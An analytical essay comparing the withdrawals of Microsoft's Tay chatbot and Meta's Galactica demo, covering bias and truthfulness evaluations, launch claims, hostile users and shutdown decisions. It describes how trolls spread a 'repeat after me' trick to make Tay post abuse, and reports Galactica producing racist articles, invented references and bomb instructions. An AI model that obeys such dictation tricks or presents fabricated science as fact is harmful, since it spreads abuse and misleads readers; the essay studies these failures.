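CrowS-Pairs, one of the tests for stereotypes, consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences in which one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. Researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, without asking it to write anything, and count how often the more stereotyped one gets the higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50, and higher scores are worse. Galactica scored 60.5, GPT-3 67.2, and OPT, a general model Meta had released earlier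 in 2022, 69.5.

Galactica's scores varied widely between groups. It came close to 50 on gender (51.9) and nationality (51.6). On sexual orientation it scored 77.4, slightly worse than GPT-3, and on age it did worse than both other models. The team reported these exceptions and suggested that Galactica did better overall because it was trained on scientific text, where stereotypes are probably rarer than in the online discussions OPT was trained on. Galactica also did better on StereoSet, a second test of stereotypes.

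CrowS-Pairs tests which of two ready-made sentences a model prefers, not what it writes when the user supplies the prejudice. A model could score a perfect 50 and still continue a racist title with a racist article, for the same reason that it would continue a title about crushed glass. Ars Technica reported that anyone could enter a racist prompt and get authoritative-sounding text in response. Gizmodo quoted one output claiming that Black people have no language of their own.

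The team tested Galactica for toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings taken from existing text, some harmless and some offensive. The team drew 5,000 openings at random and had the model continue each one 25 times. An automatic classifier estimated how likely each continuation was to be toxic. Galactica's continuations were much less toxic than those of the other models, even after offensive openings.

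Each continuation was 20 tokens long, roughly a sentence. That is enough text to detect an insult but too little to show where an article is heading. The classifier detected toxic language, which false science rarely contains. A calm paragraph recommending crushed glass as a source of minerals would probably have passed. Imitating the measured tone of a journal would improve Galactica's score even if its claims were false.

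TruthfulQA was the test closest to the problem users found. It has 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects, many of which invite a common misconception. The team used a version in which the model chooses from a list of answers, only one of which is true. The largest Galactica model got 26 percent right, compared with 21 percent for OPT and 19 percent for BLOOM, another large open model.

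The team presented this as a win over other models but added that "absolute performance is still low". It also concluded, against its own hopes for the project, that poor data could not be the only reason language models struggle with such questions, since Galactica had learned from a curated corpus and still did badly. Two days before withdrawing Galactica, Meta published evidence that the model picked the true answer to a misleading question about one time in four.

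Even this test did not cover the demo's main use, which was writing documents such as encyclopedia articles. The test required the model to make one choice from a list, but an article contains dozens of claims that the model has to supply itself. To find out how often such articles were false, the team would have had to generate a sample at the sampling temperature used in the demo and have experts check each claim. The paper reports no such score for encyclopedia entries, literature reviews or lecture notes.

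The safety section also did not cover dangerous chemistry or biology, although the model's training data included chemical formulas and protein sequences. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNET that a more advanced version might help someone make chemical weapons, and that researchers should check their models for such hazards before release. None of the reports from those two days describes Galactica itself giving anyone such help.

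### What Meta claimed and what the paper said

Anyone who read only the launch material would have expected a finished tool. According to Ars Technica, the website presented Galactica as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe". On launch day Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that users could type a text and get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything". But the website also warned visitors, in capital letters, not to follow a language model's advice without verification.

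Taylor and colleagues were more careful in the paper, writing in its list of future work that people need assurance that a model's text is "correct and factual", and that developing a layer of software to verify it is "critical for production applications". They also advised against using Galactica for general knowledge about society, and expected that larger models would still have to look up fine-grained facts in a collection of documents. The demo had no verification layer, so visitors had to check the text themselves.

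Meta's promotional list of Galactica's abilities included solving mathematical problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the largest model solved 20.4 percent at best. The paper rightly reported this as progress, since PaLM, a much larger Google model, solved 8.8 percent. But a visitor who read "solve math problems" on the website would hardly have guessed that the model failed about four out of five. Most of the paper's claims were comparisons with other models, which Meta advertised as plain statements of what Galactica could do.

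Partly verifying Galactica's references would have been fairly simple. The team had already built an index of the papers its tests drew on, which it used for keyword search. A program could have checked each generated reference against a similar index and flagged any title without a match. This would have caught many invented papers, though it couldn't have shown that a real paper supported the sentence citing it. Checking the sentences is much harder because there is no index of new scientific claims to check them against.

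The team was also closer to a product than Meta's public statements suggested. Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build Galactica into the editor as a writing assistant that would supply citations on request. Meta's later denial of any product plans may still be accurate, if the agreement had lapsed or the company's spokespeople didn't know about it. But a citation assistant inside an editor would have been a production use, and the paper had called verification critical for such uses.

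Taylor later accepted much of the blame. In remarks reproduced by Willison, he said that the team that built Galactica was overstretched, with eight people, about a tenth of the usual number for such a project. He said the team had "lost situational awareness" and released the demo of a base model "without checks". They had expected visitors to accept the model "warts and all" because the demo carried four disclaimers about hallucinations. He also complained that journalists had asked about things outside the model's field, but said the team should have known better.

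By "without checks", Taylor probably meant that nobody had systematically tried out the demo as a visitor would. Meta had done other testing, and the paper includes many pages of results. Taylor opened the demo partly to learn what scientists would ask, so the team had no collection of real requests to test beforehand. It could have gathered a small one by asking colleagues to type in titles from their own fields, which is how Black, the CNET reporter and The Conversation's researchers found Galactica's errors. Even a very small trial would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. If only a third of Galactica's articles contained a serious error, the chance of ten sound ones in a row would be less than 2 percent.

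## Were the users who exposed the faults attackers?

Many of the people who got Tay to post abuse were attackers, although Microsoft probably overstated how closely they worked together. Most of those who found serious errors in Galactica were scientists and journalists using it in ways that Meta had advertised.

A user's motive is hard to infer from a post. Someone who gets a chatbot to praise Hitler may be a convinced racist or may just want a laugh, and the tweet looks the same either way. Actions such as sharing a method, copying a trick or asking an ordinary question are easier to identify.

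| Users | Tay | Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Trolls sharing methods | 4chan users who posted instructions | No known campaign |
| People joining in for fun | Twitter users who had seen others succeed | Visitors who typed absurd titles |
| Scientists checking their own field | None known | Michael Black and the researchers who wrote in The Conversation |
| Journalists | An MIT Technology Review reporter | A CNET reporter |

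BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* followed one Twitter user who joined in after noticing what others were doing. He tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, and when it replied that it didn't comment on such things, he switched to "repeat after me".

Some of the play with Galactica was harmless. Just before Xu (2022) reported in a mathematicians' chat forum that the demo had closed, someone there posted what looks like a video game plot written by Galactica. The hero had powers resembling those of a "liquid tensor", apparently a mathematical in-joke.

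### Microsoft's "coordinated attack"

On the Thursday it took Tay offline, Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". In a later statement quoted by The Washington Post, it called this "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Microsoft named no group and published no evidence, but reporters soon pointed to 4chan. The Post held the board's trolls partly responsible for what Tay had learned. An IEEE Spectrum article, copied in the AI Incident Database, describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's account and urged users to flood it with racist, misogynistic and anti-Semitic language.

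The best evidence is the timestamped threads that Thomas collected on Exploring Possibility Space. A Twitter user had found "repeat after me" before instructions appeared on 4chan, so the board mainly spread the trick. The threads can't show how many of Tay's abusers came from 4chan, where people can post without an account or a real name. Microsoft's records might show whether the same accounts acted together, but the company has not released them.

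Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, doubted that the trolls had coordinated much. He allowed that some might have worked together, but quoted a Twitter user who said people don't need to coordinate to post silly things at a chatbot. In his view, outsiders constantly mistake the spontaneous behaviour of an online subculture for an organised conspiracy.

Whether Microsoft was right depends on what it meant by "coordinated". Nobody has published evidence of an agreed plan or a leader, but there is good evidence that people shared a working method and used it on Tay within hours. The messages about Gamergate look more like a campaign, since the Post described "a sustained effort by some" to teach Tay that supporting Gamergate was good.

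### Should Microsoft have expected it?

Microsoft's critics generally accepted that trolls had abused Tay, but thought the company should have expected it. Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, wrote that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. Researchers had observed rudeness to chatbots long before Tay. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) cites a 2001 study that found users tended to dominate chatbots, insult them and assume they were stupid.

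Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) made the fullest case that the abuse was foreseeable in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. Their argument was about learning software, which they defined as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Developers of ordinary software can test a fixed program before release and usually trace an error back to the code. Learning software keeps changing after release, so its developers can't be confident how it will behave. Miller and colleagues concluded that such software always has the kind of vulnerability Microsoft described, and that its developers should expect trouble even if they can't say what form it will take.

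They had published similar warnings in 2008 and 2011. They argued that, just as ignorance of the law is no excuse, not knowing how a program will behave doesn't excuse the people who release it. They took Microsoft's filters and stress tests as a sign that the company knew harm was possible. They argued that staff should have monitored Tay closely enough to keep offensive tweets from the public. The attackers would then have lost their "public stage" and would not have known whether they had succeeded. At the rate Tay posted, such close monitoring would have meant slowing it down or offering it to fewer people.

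The argument is weaker if users dictated most of the worst tweets, because the dangers of learning software would not explain those tweets. But Microsoft could have foreseen dictation even more easily, just by asking what people might do with a chatbot that repeats whatever they type.

Peter Lee took full responsibility for not having foreseen the attack, but wrote that a company cannot predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes". This is true of particular sentences and tricks, but it doesn't answer Miller and colleagues, who wanted Microsoft to plan for hostile users in general. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, also thought Microsoft should have known better, since the state of the art already set a higher standard, but gave it credit for taking responsibility for its mistake. She contrasted the company with Tony Veale, a Twitter bot maker who had insisted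 at a conference that people who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency.

### Whom the public blamed

To study what people on Twitter said about Tay, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 with one of three hashtags about the chatbot. They chose tweets that commented on Tay's actions or personality, and read a sample of Tay's own tweets. After sorting the comments by wording and tone, they compared their separate impressions to look for blind spots.

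They found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that users had corrupted, and blamed Twitter, millennials or humanity in general. One commenter asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay had merely held up a mirror to what people find funny. Others saw Tay as a threat, a sign that technology was escaping human control, and compared it to the killer machines in the *Terminator* films. A few suspected that the chatbot was part of a plot to study human weaknesses and manipulate society.

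Both reactions largely leave out Microsoft's decisions. Of the ten sample comments that Neff and Nagy print, only one comes close to criticising the launch, with a joke about executives who connect a film villain to the internet. Neff and Nagy found neither reaction satisfying and proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for the way a chatbot's design and its users together produce its behaviour. The term describes Tay's tweets well, but it doesn't settle how much blame Microsoft and the users each deserve.

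The study shows how people talked about blame, but not how common each view was, because Neff and Nagy picked the tweets for their content and gave no count for either reaction. People who use a hashtag about a scandal are also unlikely to be typical of Tay's users. Neff and Nagy didn't try to establish who had attacked Tay or how Tay had become offensive. When they mention organised users, they rely on press reports about 4chan and 8chan, a similar message board.

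### Why a few hostile users are enough

A chatbot can fail publicly even if almost everyone treats it well. Suppose a chatbot launches with 100,000 users, and one in 1,000 is hostile. If each of those 100 hostile users tries 50 times to get an offensive reply, and one attempt in 500 succeeds, their 5,000 attempts will produce about ten failures to share. The chance that they get none is roughly 1 in 22,000.

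Suppose the other 99,900 people also send 50 messages each and never receive an offensive reply. The ten failures then amount to one in every 500,000 replies, so the chatbot's average record looks excellent. But the ten screenshots can still reach millions of people.

The example assumes that the hostile users work independently. If one of them publishes a trick that works half the time, the same 5,000 attempts will produce 2,500 failures. This is why the instructions someone posted on 4chan mattered, even if there was no plan behind the post.

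A trial with ordinary users would probably miss the problem. A group of 500 people drawn at random from the same population has a 61 percent chance of containing no hostile user. Even if it contains one, that person's 50 attempts will probably fail, so the trial has about a 5 percent chance of revealing an offensive reply. Microsoft's user studies with diverse groups could therefore have gone well without showing that Tay was safe on Twitter.

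### Why XiaoIce misled Microsoft

XiaoIce's record, which seemed to be much better evidence than any trial, came from people who mostly wanted to talk to it. By 2016 XiaoIce had held more than 10 billion conversations, according to Neff and Nagy, and its team claimed that its stored scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations. Someone trying to break a chatbot looks for the rare message that makes it fail, and billions of friendly conversations may never include that message.

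Neff and Nagy emphasised that XiaoIce ran mainly on Weibo and WeChat, which they described as less public than Tay's platform, Twitter, a site already known for harassment and pranks. An offensive reply in a private chat has one reader unless that person shares it, but on Twitter it was public immediately, which rewarded the user and showed others what worked. Privacy is only a partial defence, though, since people on 4chan and 8chan also shared screenshots of private conversations with Tay.

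Moderation may also have helped. Chinese platforms remove a lot of political content, which could have discouraged people from provoking XiaoIce or hidden the results. Neff and Nagy don't examine this possibility. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had released a similar bot in Japan, also without comparable trouble. Japan has no equivalent system, so censorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

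Microsoft had treated the American launch as a test of a different culture, but the effects of national culture are hard to separate from the habits of a particular website. Neff and Nagy wrote of a "platform-specific culture", which would mean that Tay might have done better among Americans on a quieter service. Tay also ran on Kik and GroupMe, but its tweets attracted far more attention than anything it wrote there, perhaps because people behaved better on those services or because fewer people could see what happened.

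Tay and XiaoIce may also have differed in important ways. Neff and Nagy refer to "the same code" in one passage and "functionally similar code" in another, and Microsoft has not said whether XiaoIce would repeat a user's words on request. If it wouldn't, its record was weak evidence about Tay's most damaging feature.

The best explanation is probably that Tay's conversations were public, because that would explain both the trolls' incentive and how quickly their method spread. But Tay and XiaoIce differed in platform, country and perhaps software, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. XiaoIce's lack of a scandal also doesn't prove that it never wrote anything offensive.

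### Did users misuse Galactica?

Yann LeCun blamed Galactica's users. After the demo closed, he tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". According to *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, he also linked approvingly to a post suggesting that people like Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, had caused the withdrawal by abusing Galactica.

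LeCun also made a more substantial defence. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported his view that Galactica was a demo rather than a finished product, and a convenience like a driving assistant in a car. Users would still have to do their own scientific thinking. On this view, giving the demo a silly title and posting the result proved little, because no scientist would write a paper that way.

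Ross Taylor made a narrower complaint, both to Lambert and in the remarks that Willison reproduced. He said that many visitors had been "malicious" in their prompts and that journalists had "queried it outside its domain". Requests for jokes were of little use to a team that wanted to collect scientific questions, although they showed what a public demo would attract.

Michael Black, the Max Planck director, thought the model was dangerous because its errors sounded authoritative and could mislead a reader who trusted it. Simon Greenhill, a scientist quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, expected the model to help fraudulent publishers and cheating students. LeCun replied that people had largely not misused language models in the ways critics predicted. This is a reasonable answer to Greenhill, at least for 2022, but a weaker one to Black, because an honest researcher can repeat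 a false statement without misusing the model.

The misuse charge can be tested against Meta's advertising. The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline* reproduces the launch tweet, which offered to summarise literature, solve mathematical problems, "generate Wiki articles" and write scientific code. LeCun had promised papers with relevant references. The reported failures compare with these offers as follows:

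- **Invented references and false summaries:** Users who found these were doing what Meta had advertised. So were the researchers who asked for explanations of concepts in their own fields, since The Conversation noted that the press release had promoted plain-language explanations of technical papers.
- **Lecture notes on bone biology:** The launch tweet didn't list lecture notes, but the subject was well within a scientific model's domain.
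- **Articles on space bears and crushed glass:** The users chose absurd subjects, but they asked for the kind of document that Meta had offered.
- **Racist articles:** These came closest to deliberate misuse, because users supplied the prejudice themselves. They still showed that Galactica would give it the form of a scientific text.
- **Poems and video-game plots:** These were outside the model's domain, and failures here said little about its value to scientists.

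LeCun told Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, that people were not meant to judge Galactica by the quick trials they were sharing on Twitter. Davis replied that if Meta didn't want visitors to submit titles for wiki articles, it should not have invited them to on the home page. His reply answers the complaint about absurd titles fairly well. Such titles also let people with no scientific training test the demo.

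Taylor told Lambert about another fault that visitors could run into without any bad intent. His team had blocked certain words, and he said the filter offended people by also catching words that were harmless in context. A researcher who typed such a word for a legitimate purpose would have been using the demo as Meta intended.

LeCun and Taylor had a stronger point about selection. People post surprising failures more readily than ordinary successes, so the examples on Twitter made Galactica look worse than a random sample would have. Some experts were impressed, including Jim Fan of Nvidia, who called it "a huge milestone". But selection can't easily explain why Black found every answer wrong or biased when he asked about things he knew.

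Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, took a middle position in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. He praised the research, saw exciting uses for the model and asked critics to treat its developers with respect. But he also saw a risk of large-scale fakery, and wished Meta had assessed the benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo. He did not recommend "move fast and break things" for products that could do significant harm.

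Ng thought distrust of Meta had made the reaction harsher. He compared Galactica with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the smaller company Stability AI had released with few safeguards and, in his view, little criticism. Taylor agreed about the distrust, telling Lambert that the 2016 American election was still on people's minds. Meta's reputation probably affected the tone of the criticism. But Galactica was presented as a tool for summarising the scientific literature, so people had reason to judge it by a different standard from an image generator, whoever released it.

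### How well "adversarial public" fits

Some reporters applied the label to both cases. Hot Air's *Meta's new AI model immediately produces racist, inaccurate scientific papers* (2022) reprinted an Ars Technica passage about "adversarial users running tests" who had got realistic nonsense out of Galactica. "Adversarial" is accurate for people who set out to make the model write something ridiculous or racist. It fits Black and the CNET reporter poorly, because they were checking whether Galactica worked, and a reliable tool would have given them correct answers.

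The label "attackers" fits Tay's hostile users well, even though "coordinated attack" claims more than the evidence supports. Without them, Tay would probably still have posted an occasional embarrassing reply, like the one it sent to the reporter who wrote MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). A few such replies might have caused bad publicity, but Microsoft would have had much less reason to take the chatbot offline within a day. Without its hostile users, Galactica would have written fewer articles about crushed glass, but scientists would still have found false statements and invented references in their own fields.

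## Who took the systems offline, and why?

Microsoft took Tay offline and Meta closed the Galactica demo, but neither company has publicly named the person who made the decision. Microsoft said the same day that it had acted because of abuse by users. Meta gave no reason at the time, and people who worked on or oversaw Galactica have since given explanations that don't fully agree.

Bad publicity did not always lead to withdrawal. Three months before Galactica, Meta kept its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online after the bot repeated stereotypes about Jews.

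### Tay's last hours

Microsoft seems to have tried to repair Tay before switching it off. The Washington Post gave this explanation for Tay's near-identical replies about Gamergate. If the newspaper was right, staff were reading Tay's tweets on launch day and at first corrected them one subject at a time.

Such corrections did little to stop dictated tweets. According to Thomas's timestamps, instructions for using "repeat after me" were on 4chan by about 16:55 on Wednesday. Tay's sign-off tweet, which Snopes reproduced, is dated Thursday. If both times are in the same US time zone, Tay kept posting for at least seven hours after the trick became public. At its average rate, it would have posted about 42,000 tweets in seven hours. Nothing in the sign-off suggested trouble: "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx".

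Microsoft sent reporters at least two versions of a statement that Thursday. In the shorter one, also printed by Snopes, the company wrote, "We're making some adjustments to Tay," and did not mention a shutdown. HeraldNet's *Microsoft takes bot ‘Tay’ offline after offensive remarks* included the longer version. In it, Microsoft called Tay a social and cultural experiment as well as a technical one, blamed a coordinated effort by users, and wrote that "as a result" it had taken the chatbot offline.

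The shorter version probably came first, though the reports don't include the time of either. The wording suggests that Microsoft initially described the problem as something to repair. But Microsoft may have sent both versions after Tay signed off, so the wording doesn't prove that the company still hoped to keep Tay running that morning. When NPR (2016) asked how Tay's algorithm was written, the company declined to comment.

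Microsoft also said that it "became aware" of the abuse within 24 hours of the launch. Tay was online for only about 16 hours, so this doesn't narrow down when staff noticed. The company didn't say whether they spotted the abuse themselves or heard about it from users and journalists.

### Microsoft's apology

In his apology on Microsoft's blog on Friday 25 March, Peter Lee accepted responsibility for not foreseeing what happened. He still thought Twitter was "the logical place" to reach a massive group of users, and did not discuss whether it had been the wrong place to launch. He also did not discuss the hours between the first abusive tweets and the shutdown.

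Lee also said Microsoft would bring Tay back "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent" that conflicted with the company's principles and values. Nobody outside Microsoft could have checked whether it met this condition, because Lee named no test or date, and "better" could mean a small improvement. But the condition required more than fixing "the specific vulnerability", and Lee said separately that staff were already working on that. Removing the echo feature would not have stopped Tay's captions or the answers that users had not dictated.

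Microsoft was still working on Tay five days after the apology. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally released the chatbot on Twitter again while testing it on 30 March, and Tay posted some tweets about drugs. Lee's talk of a return was therefore probably sincere when he wrote it.

### Why did Meta close the Galactica demo?

Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, Vice reported. Papers with Code announced the pause in a notice, where it thanked people for their feedback but did not say what the feedback was, why it called for a pause or what would end the pause. When Vice asked Meta for comment, the company pointed to the notice. MIT Technology Review asked why Meta had removed the demo and got the same answer, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database.

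Yann LeCun was more forthcoming, complaining about misuse but also telling a reporter that Meta had removed the demo because the team was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter", a remark that Gizmodo repeated. In February 2023, when people asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get Llama, Meta's next language model, he answered that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face".

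Joelle Pineau gave a different reason a year after the closure, telling VentureBeat that Meta had pulled the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She thought the public had expected a product that could write their papers, and that the gap between that expectation and the state of the research was too big. She conceded that Meta had "probably misjudged" the expectations and had released the model without a guide to responsible use.

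LeCun and Pineau disagree about what mattered most in the decision to close the demo, though both could be right about the team's concerns, since a team can be upset by criticism and also worry that visitors will believe the model. If the criticism mattered most, as LeCun suggested, politer critics might have kept the demo open. But if Meta was mainly worried about visitors believing the model, it would have had reason to close the demo as soon as it saw them treating the output as reliable, however polite the critics were.

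Each explanation also suits the person who gave it. LeCun spoke at the time, but he was in the middle of a public quarrel and blamed his opponents. Pineau spoke when Meta was having much more success with Llama, and her version made the closure look responsible. Meta closed the public page but left the models available to researchers, which fits her reason fairly well because it would protect the people most likely to be misled. Closing the page would also have given the team some relief from Twitter.

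The demo already carried four disclaimers about hallucinations, which complicates Pineau's account. Meta must have decided within two days that the disclaimers were not enough. The published examples came from people who had caught the errors, so if Meta was worried that others would believe them, it withdrew the demo as a precaution.

Ross Taylor, who led the research, has cast doubt on the public explanations without offering another. He told Lambert that the criticism had been overblown but had "reached a critical point where things didn't work out". He also said that he was not sure he could discuss the demo's removal, and that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons".

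Taylor was close to the events, so his remark is good evidence that something about the closure remains unpublished, but it doesn't show what. He may have meant an order from senior management, a legal problem, a quarrel inside the company or something trivial. The remark also doesn't show that LeCun or Pineau said anything false, because each could have given a real reason and left out another.

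Legal worry is a plausible reason for the withdrawal. Taylor also told Lambert that Meta's leadership had earlier opposed a plan for Papers with Code to host AI models, because hosting might expose the company to legal risk. The demo had also produced worse things than invented references. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* reports that it gave simple instructions for making a bomb, and Greene (2022), a journalist, got it to write an encyclopedia entry on the benefits of suicide. Meta's lawyers might have objected to such output, but nobody involved has said that they did.

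Meta would also have struggled to fix the demo while it was running, because critics complained of opposite faults. The filter let through the bomb instructions, yet Willie Agnew, a computer scientist quoted by Vice, found that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Tightening the word filter would have blocked more legitimate research, loosening it would have let through more abuse, and neither change would have corrected the false statements in ordinary articles.

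### BlenderBot 3, which Meta kept online

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a general chatbot built on its large language model OPT-175B, to adults in the United States in early August 2022. The company wanted to improve the chatbot by collecting conversations and users' ratings of its replies. Within days people were sharing its worst answers. Fortune (2022) reported on 8 August that the chatbot had called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich", given conflicting views of Donald Trump and asked someone for offensive jokes.

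Pineau, who would later explain Galactica's withdrawal, defended keeping the BlenderBot demo open. In an update a few days after the launch (Meta, 2022), she called the offensive responses "painful" to see, but argued that researchers need public demos to build robust chatbots and to close the gap between research systems and products. Peter Lee had made a similar case for public testing when he apologized for Tay, after Microsoft had switched it off. Meta had also warned people in its launch announcement, quoted by Fortune, that BlenderBot "can still make rude or offensive comments" despite its safeguards.

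The update included figures. Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of the participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the chatbot's messages:

| What users flagged | Share of messages | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 0.11% | 290 |
| Nonsensical | 1.36% | 3,500 |
| Off-topic | 1% | 2,600 |

Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that people had flagged 0.16 percent of replies as rude or inappropriate in the company's own tests. By this measure, the live chatbot was doing slightly better than Meta had expected. Meta may have seen the headlines as being about a few hundred bad replies of a kind it had already predicted.

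The measure is weak because it depends on users to report bad replies. Three quarters of participants gave no feedback, and users trying to elicit an anti-Semitic remark had little reason to flag one. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 332*, quotes a later paper in which Meta's researchers reported that about 30 percent of participants had held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. The true share of offensive replies was probably higher than 0.11 percent, though nobody can say by how much.

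Meta could tolerate a failure rate that Microsoft could not, because BlenderBot answered people in separate conversations and Tay answered them in public tweets.

Keeping BlenderBot 3 online also gave Meta much more data. It eventually released over 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share, according to ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, about five times the number it had when Pineau defended the demo. The researchers used these conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Clark reports that evaluators rated 94.4 percent of the successor's responses as good, against 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3, and that it gave safer answers in difficult conversations. These are Meta's own results, but they support Pineau's argument that the demo had research value. Taylor's team had wanted visitors' queries for a similar purpose, but it gave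 up most of what it might have collected by closing after two days.

Meta never published a comparison of the two decisions. Fortune (2023) noted only that the company credited both releases with producing useful feedback. Meta most likely treated them differently because the harms differed. Readers can usually recognise an insult or a conspiracy theory from a chatbot, but they may believe a false scientific article, a danger Pineau named when explaining Galactica's withdrawal. Meta had also promoted BlenderBot as a chatbot that would make mistakes and learn from them, but Galactica as a tool for scientific work. The bad press over BlenderBot in August may also have made Meta less willing to endure more in November. If Taylor's undisclosed reasons were decisive, these differences may have mattered little.

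### Public outcry or internal monitoring?

Public criticism prompted Galactica's withdrawal. LeCun cited the vitriol, Papers with Code cited feedback from the community, and Taylor cited criticism that had reached a critical point. None of them mentioned a measurement by Meta, such as a count of false articles or visitor complaints. Meta may have kept such counts, but it published no figures for Galactica like those it had released for BlenderBot.

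It is less certain what prompted Microsoft to take Tay offline. The Gamergate replies suggest that staff were monitoring the chatbot, while Microsoft's phrase "became aware" fits either monitoring or complaints. Staff reading Tay's tweets would also have seen the public's replies to them, so Microsoft probably acted on both.

Neither company is known to have announced before launch what would make it take its system offline, or how much abuse or error it would accept. Either may have had an internal rule, such as requiring staff to call a senior manager after a certain number of offensive posts. Even for BlenderBot, for which it had rates from both testing and the live demo, Meta did not say how high the live rate would have to rise before it closed the page.

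## What did the shutdowns undo, and what could not be taken back?

The shutdowns stopped Tay from tweeting and closed Meta's Galactica demo, but they did not remove the copies other people already had. Screenshots of Tay's worst tweets are still online, and people can still download Galactica's weights and run the model themselves. Microsoft also accidentally put Tay back on Twitter for a short time during a test six days after the shutdown.

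How much a company can reverse depends on who holds the thing it wants back:

| What the launch created | Tay | Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Running service | Undone, after one accidental return | Undone for Meta's own demo |
| Published text | Partly undone: Microsoft deleted many tweets and hid the account | Not undone: visitors had posted it themselves |
| Other people's copies of the text | Not undone | Not undone |
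| Model weights | Nothing to undo: Microsoft released no files | Not undone |
| What the system learned from users | Unknown | Nothing to undo: training had ended before the launch |
| Data collected from users | Unknown | Unknown |
| The company's reputation | Partly undone | Partly undone |

### Tay's accidental return

Tay started tweeting again on 30 March 2016. The Independent's *TayTweets* reported that the account became public again that morning, which implies that Microsoft had hidden it after the shutdown. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, and then began repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest..."

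International Business Times' *TayandYou Twitter Bot* traced the repetition to the way Tay addressed its replies:

1. Tay posted a reply that began with its own Twitter handle.
2. Twitter treated the reply as a new message to Tay.
3. Tay answered that message, again beginning with its own handle, and the cycle started over.

The sentence looks like a canned reply for people who send messages too quickly. If it was, Tay triggered it by writing to itself faster than any person could type, and the reply meant to slow the conversation down kept it going.

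The handle is also why so many people saw the messages. Twitter normally showed a reply only to people who followed both the sender and the person addressed. Tay was replying to itself, so the replies went to all its followers. International Business Times put their number at 214,000, and Fortune (2016) wrote that the messages took over their feeds at a rate of several per second.

Counts of the messages differ. International Business Times mentioned hundreds of replies, while Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes, gives 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, or 280 a minute, almost three times Tay's average on launch day. The higher figure is more plausible, since at several tweets per second Tay would have passed a thousand within minutes.

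Microsoft stopped the chatbot and made the account private. According to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016), the company said it had accidentally turned the account back on while fixing the previous week's problems. Russell Thomas speculated on his blog that someone had hacked the account. Microsoft's explanation is more likely, because Peter Lee had already said staff were working on the fault.

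The accident was possible because the shutdown had left Tay's software, its account, its permission to post and its audience of more than 200,000 in place. A developer that wants to keep working on a withdrawn system can test it on a separate account without followers and cancel the access key that lets it post to the public one, so that switching it on by mistake has no public effect. A cap on tweets per minute would also have limited how many tweets the loop produced.

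Such precautions delay a system's return. The delay would have been only a minor problem for Microsoft, since Lee had promised not to restore Tay until the company could better anticipate malicious users. Tay's return was mostly a nuisance, but it could have been worse. If "repeat after me" still worked, anyone who noticed that Tay was back could have used it.

Meta is not known to have had a similar accident with Galactica. Its notice described the demo as "paused", but Papers with Code later edited the public description of its software. An early version of the description, preserved in another user's copy on the code-hosting site GitHub, reads "A demo is available at galactica.org". The later version, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists that address only for "more information". The edit suggests that the team no longer expected to reopen the demo soon.

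### Deleted tweets and surviving screenshots

International Business Times reported that Microsoft deleted most of Tay's most controversial tweets. On 31 March, the day after the accidental return, Snopes found that Tay's account was protected and its tweets were no longer visible. Protecting a Twitter account hides its tweets from the public but not from existing followers, so only deletion removes a tweet for everyone.

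Neither step affected copies elsewhere. The Snopes article that described the tweets as invisible also reproduced several of them. Know Your Meme collected screenshots, and news reports had printed Tay's worst remarks. Removing these copies would have required Microsoft to persuade every publisher and user who had posted them, including users who had provoked the tweets in order to share them.

By deleting Tay's side of a thread, Microsoft also removed evidence that could have shown Tay was only echoing someone, while the more damaging screenshot stayed in circulation. The deletions made it harder for outsiders to check whether Tay had reused dictated text. Some Twitter users used the hashtag #JusticeForTay to protest what they saw as Microsoft's editing of the chatbot.

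Microsoft still had good reason to delete the tweets. Some of them insulted real people, and leaving them up would have kept the abuse on an official company account. A company can preserve the evidence by saving the full threads privately before deleting them. Microsoft may have done this, but it has not published the threads.

Meta had even less text to delete. Galactica showed each article only to the visitor who requested it, and the article became public only if that visitor posted it. The examples that embarrassed Meta were therefore on other people's accounts, and they stayed there after Meta closed the demo.

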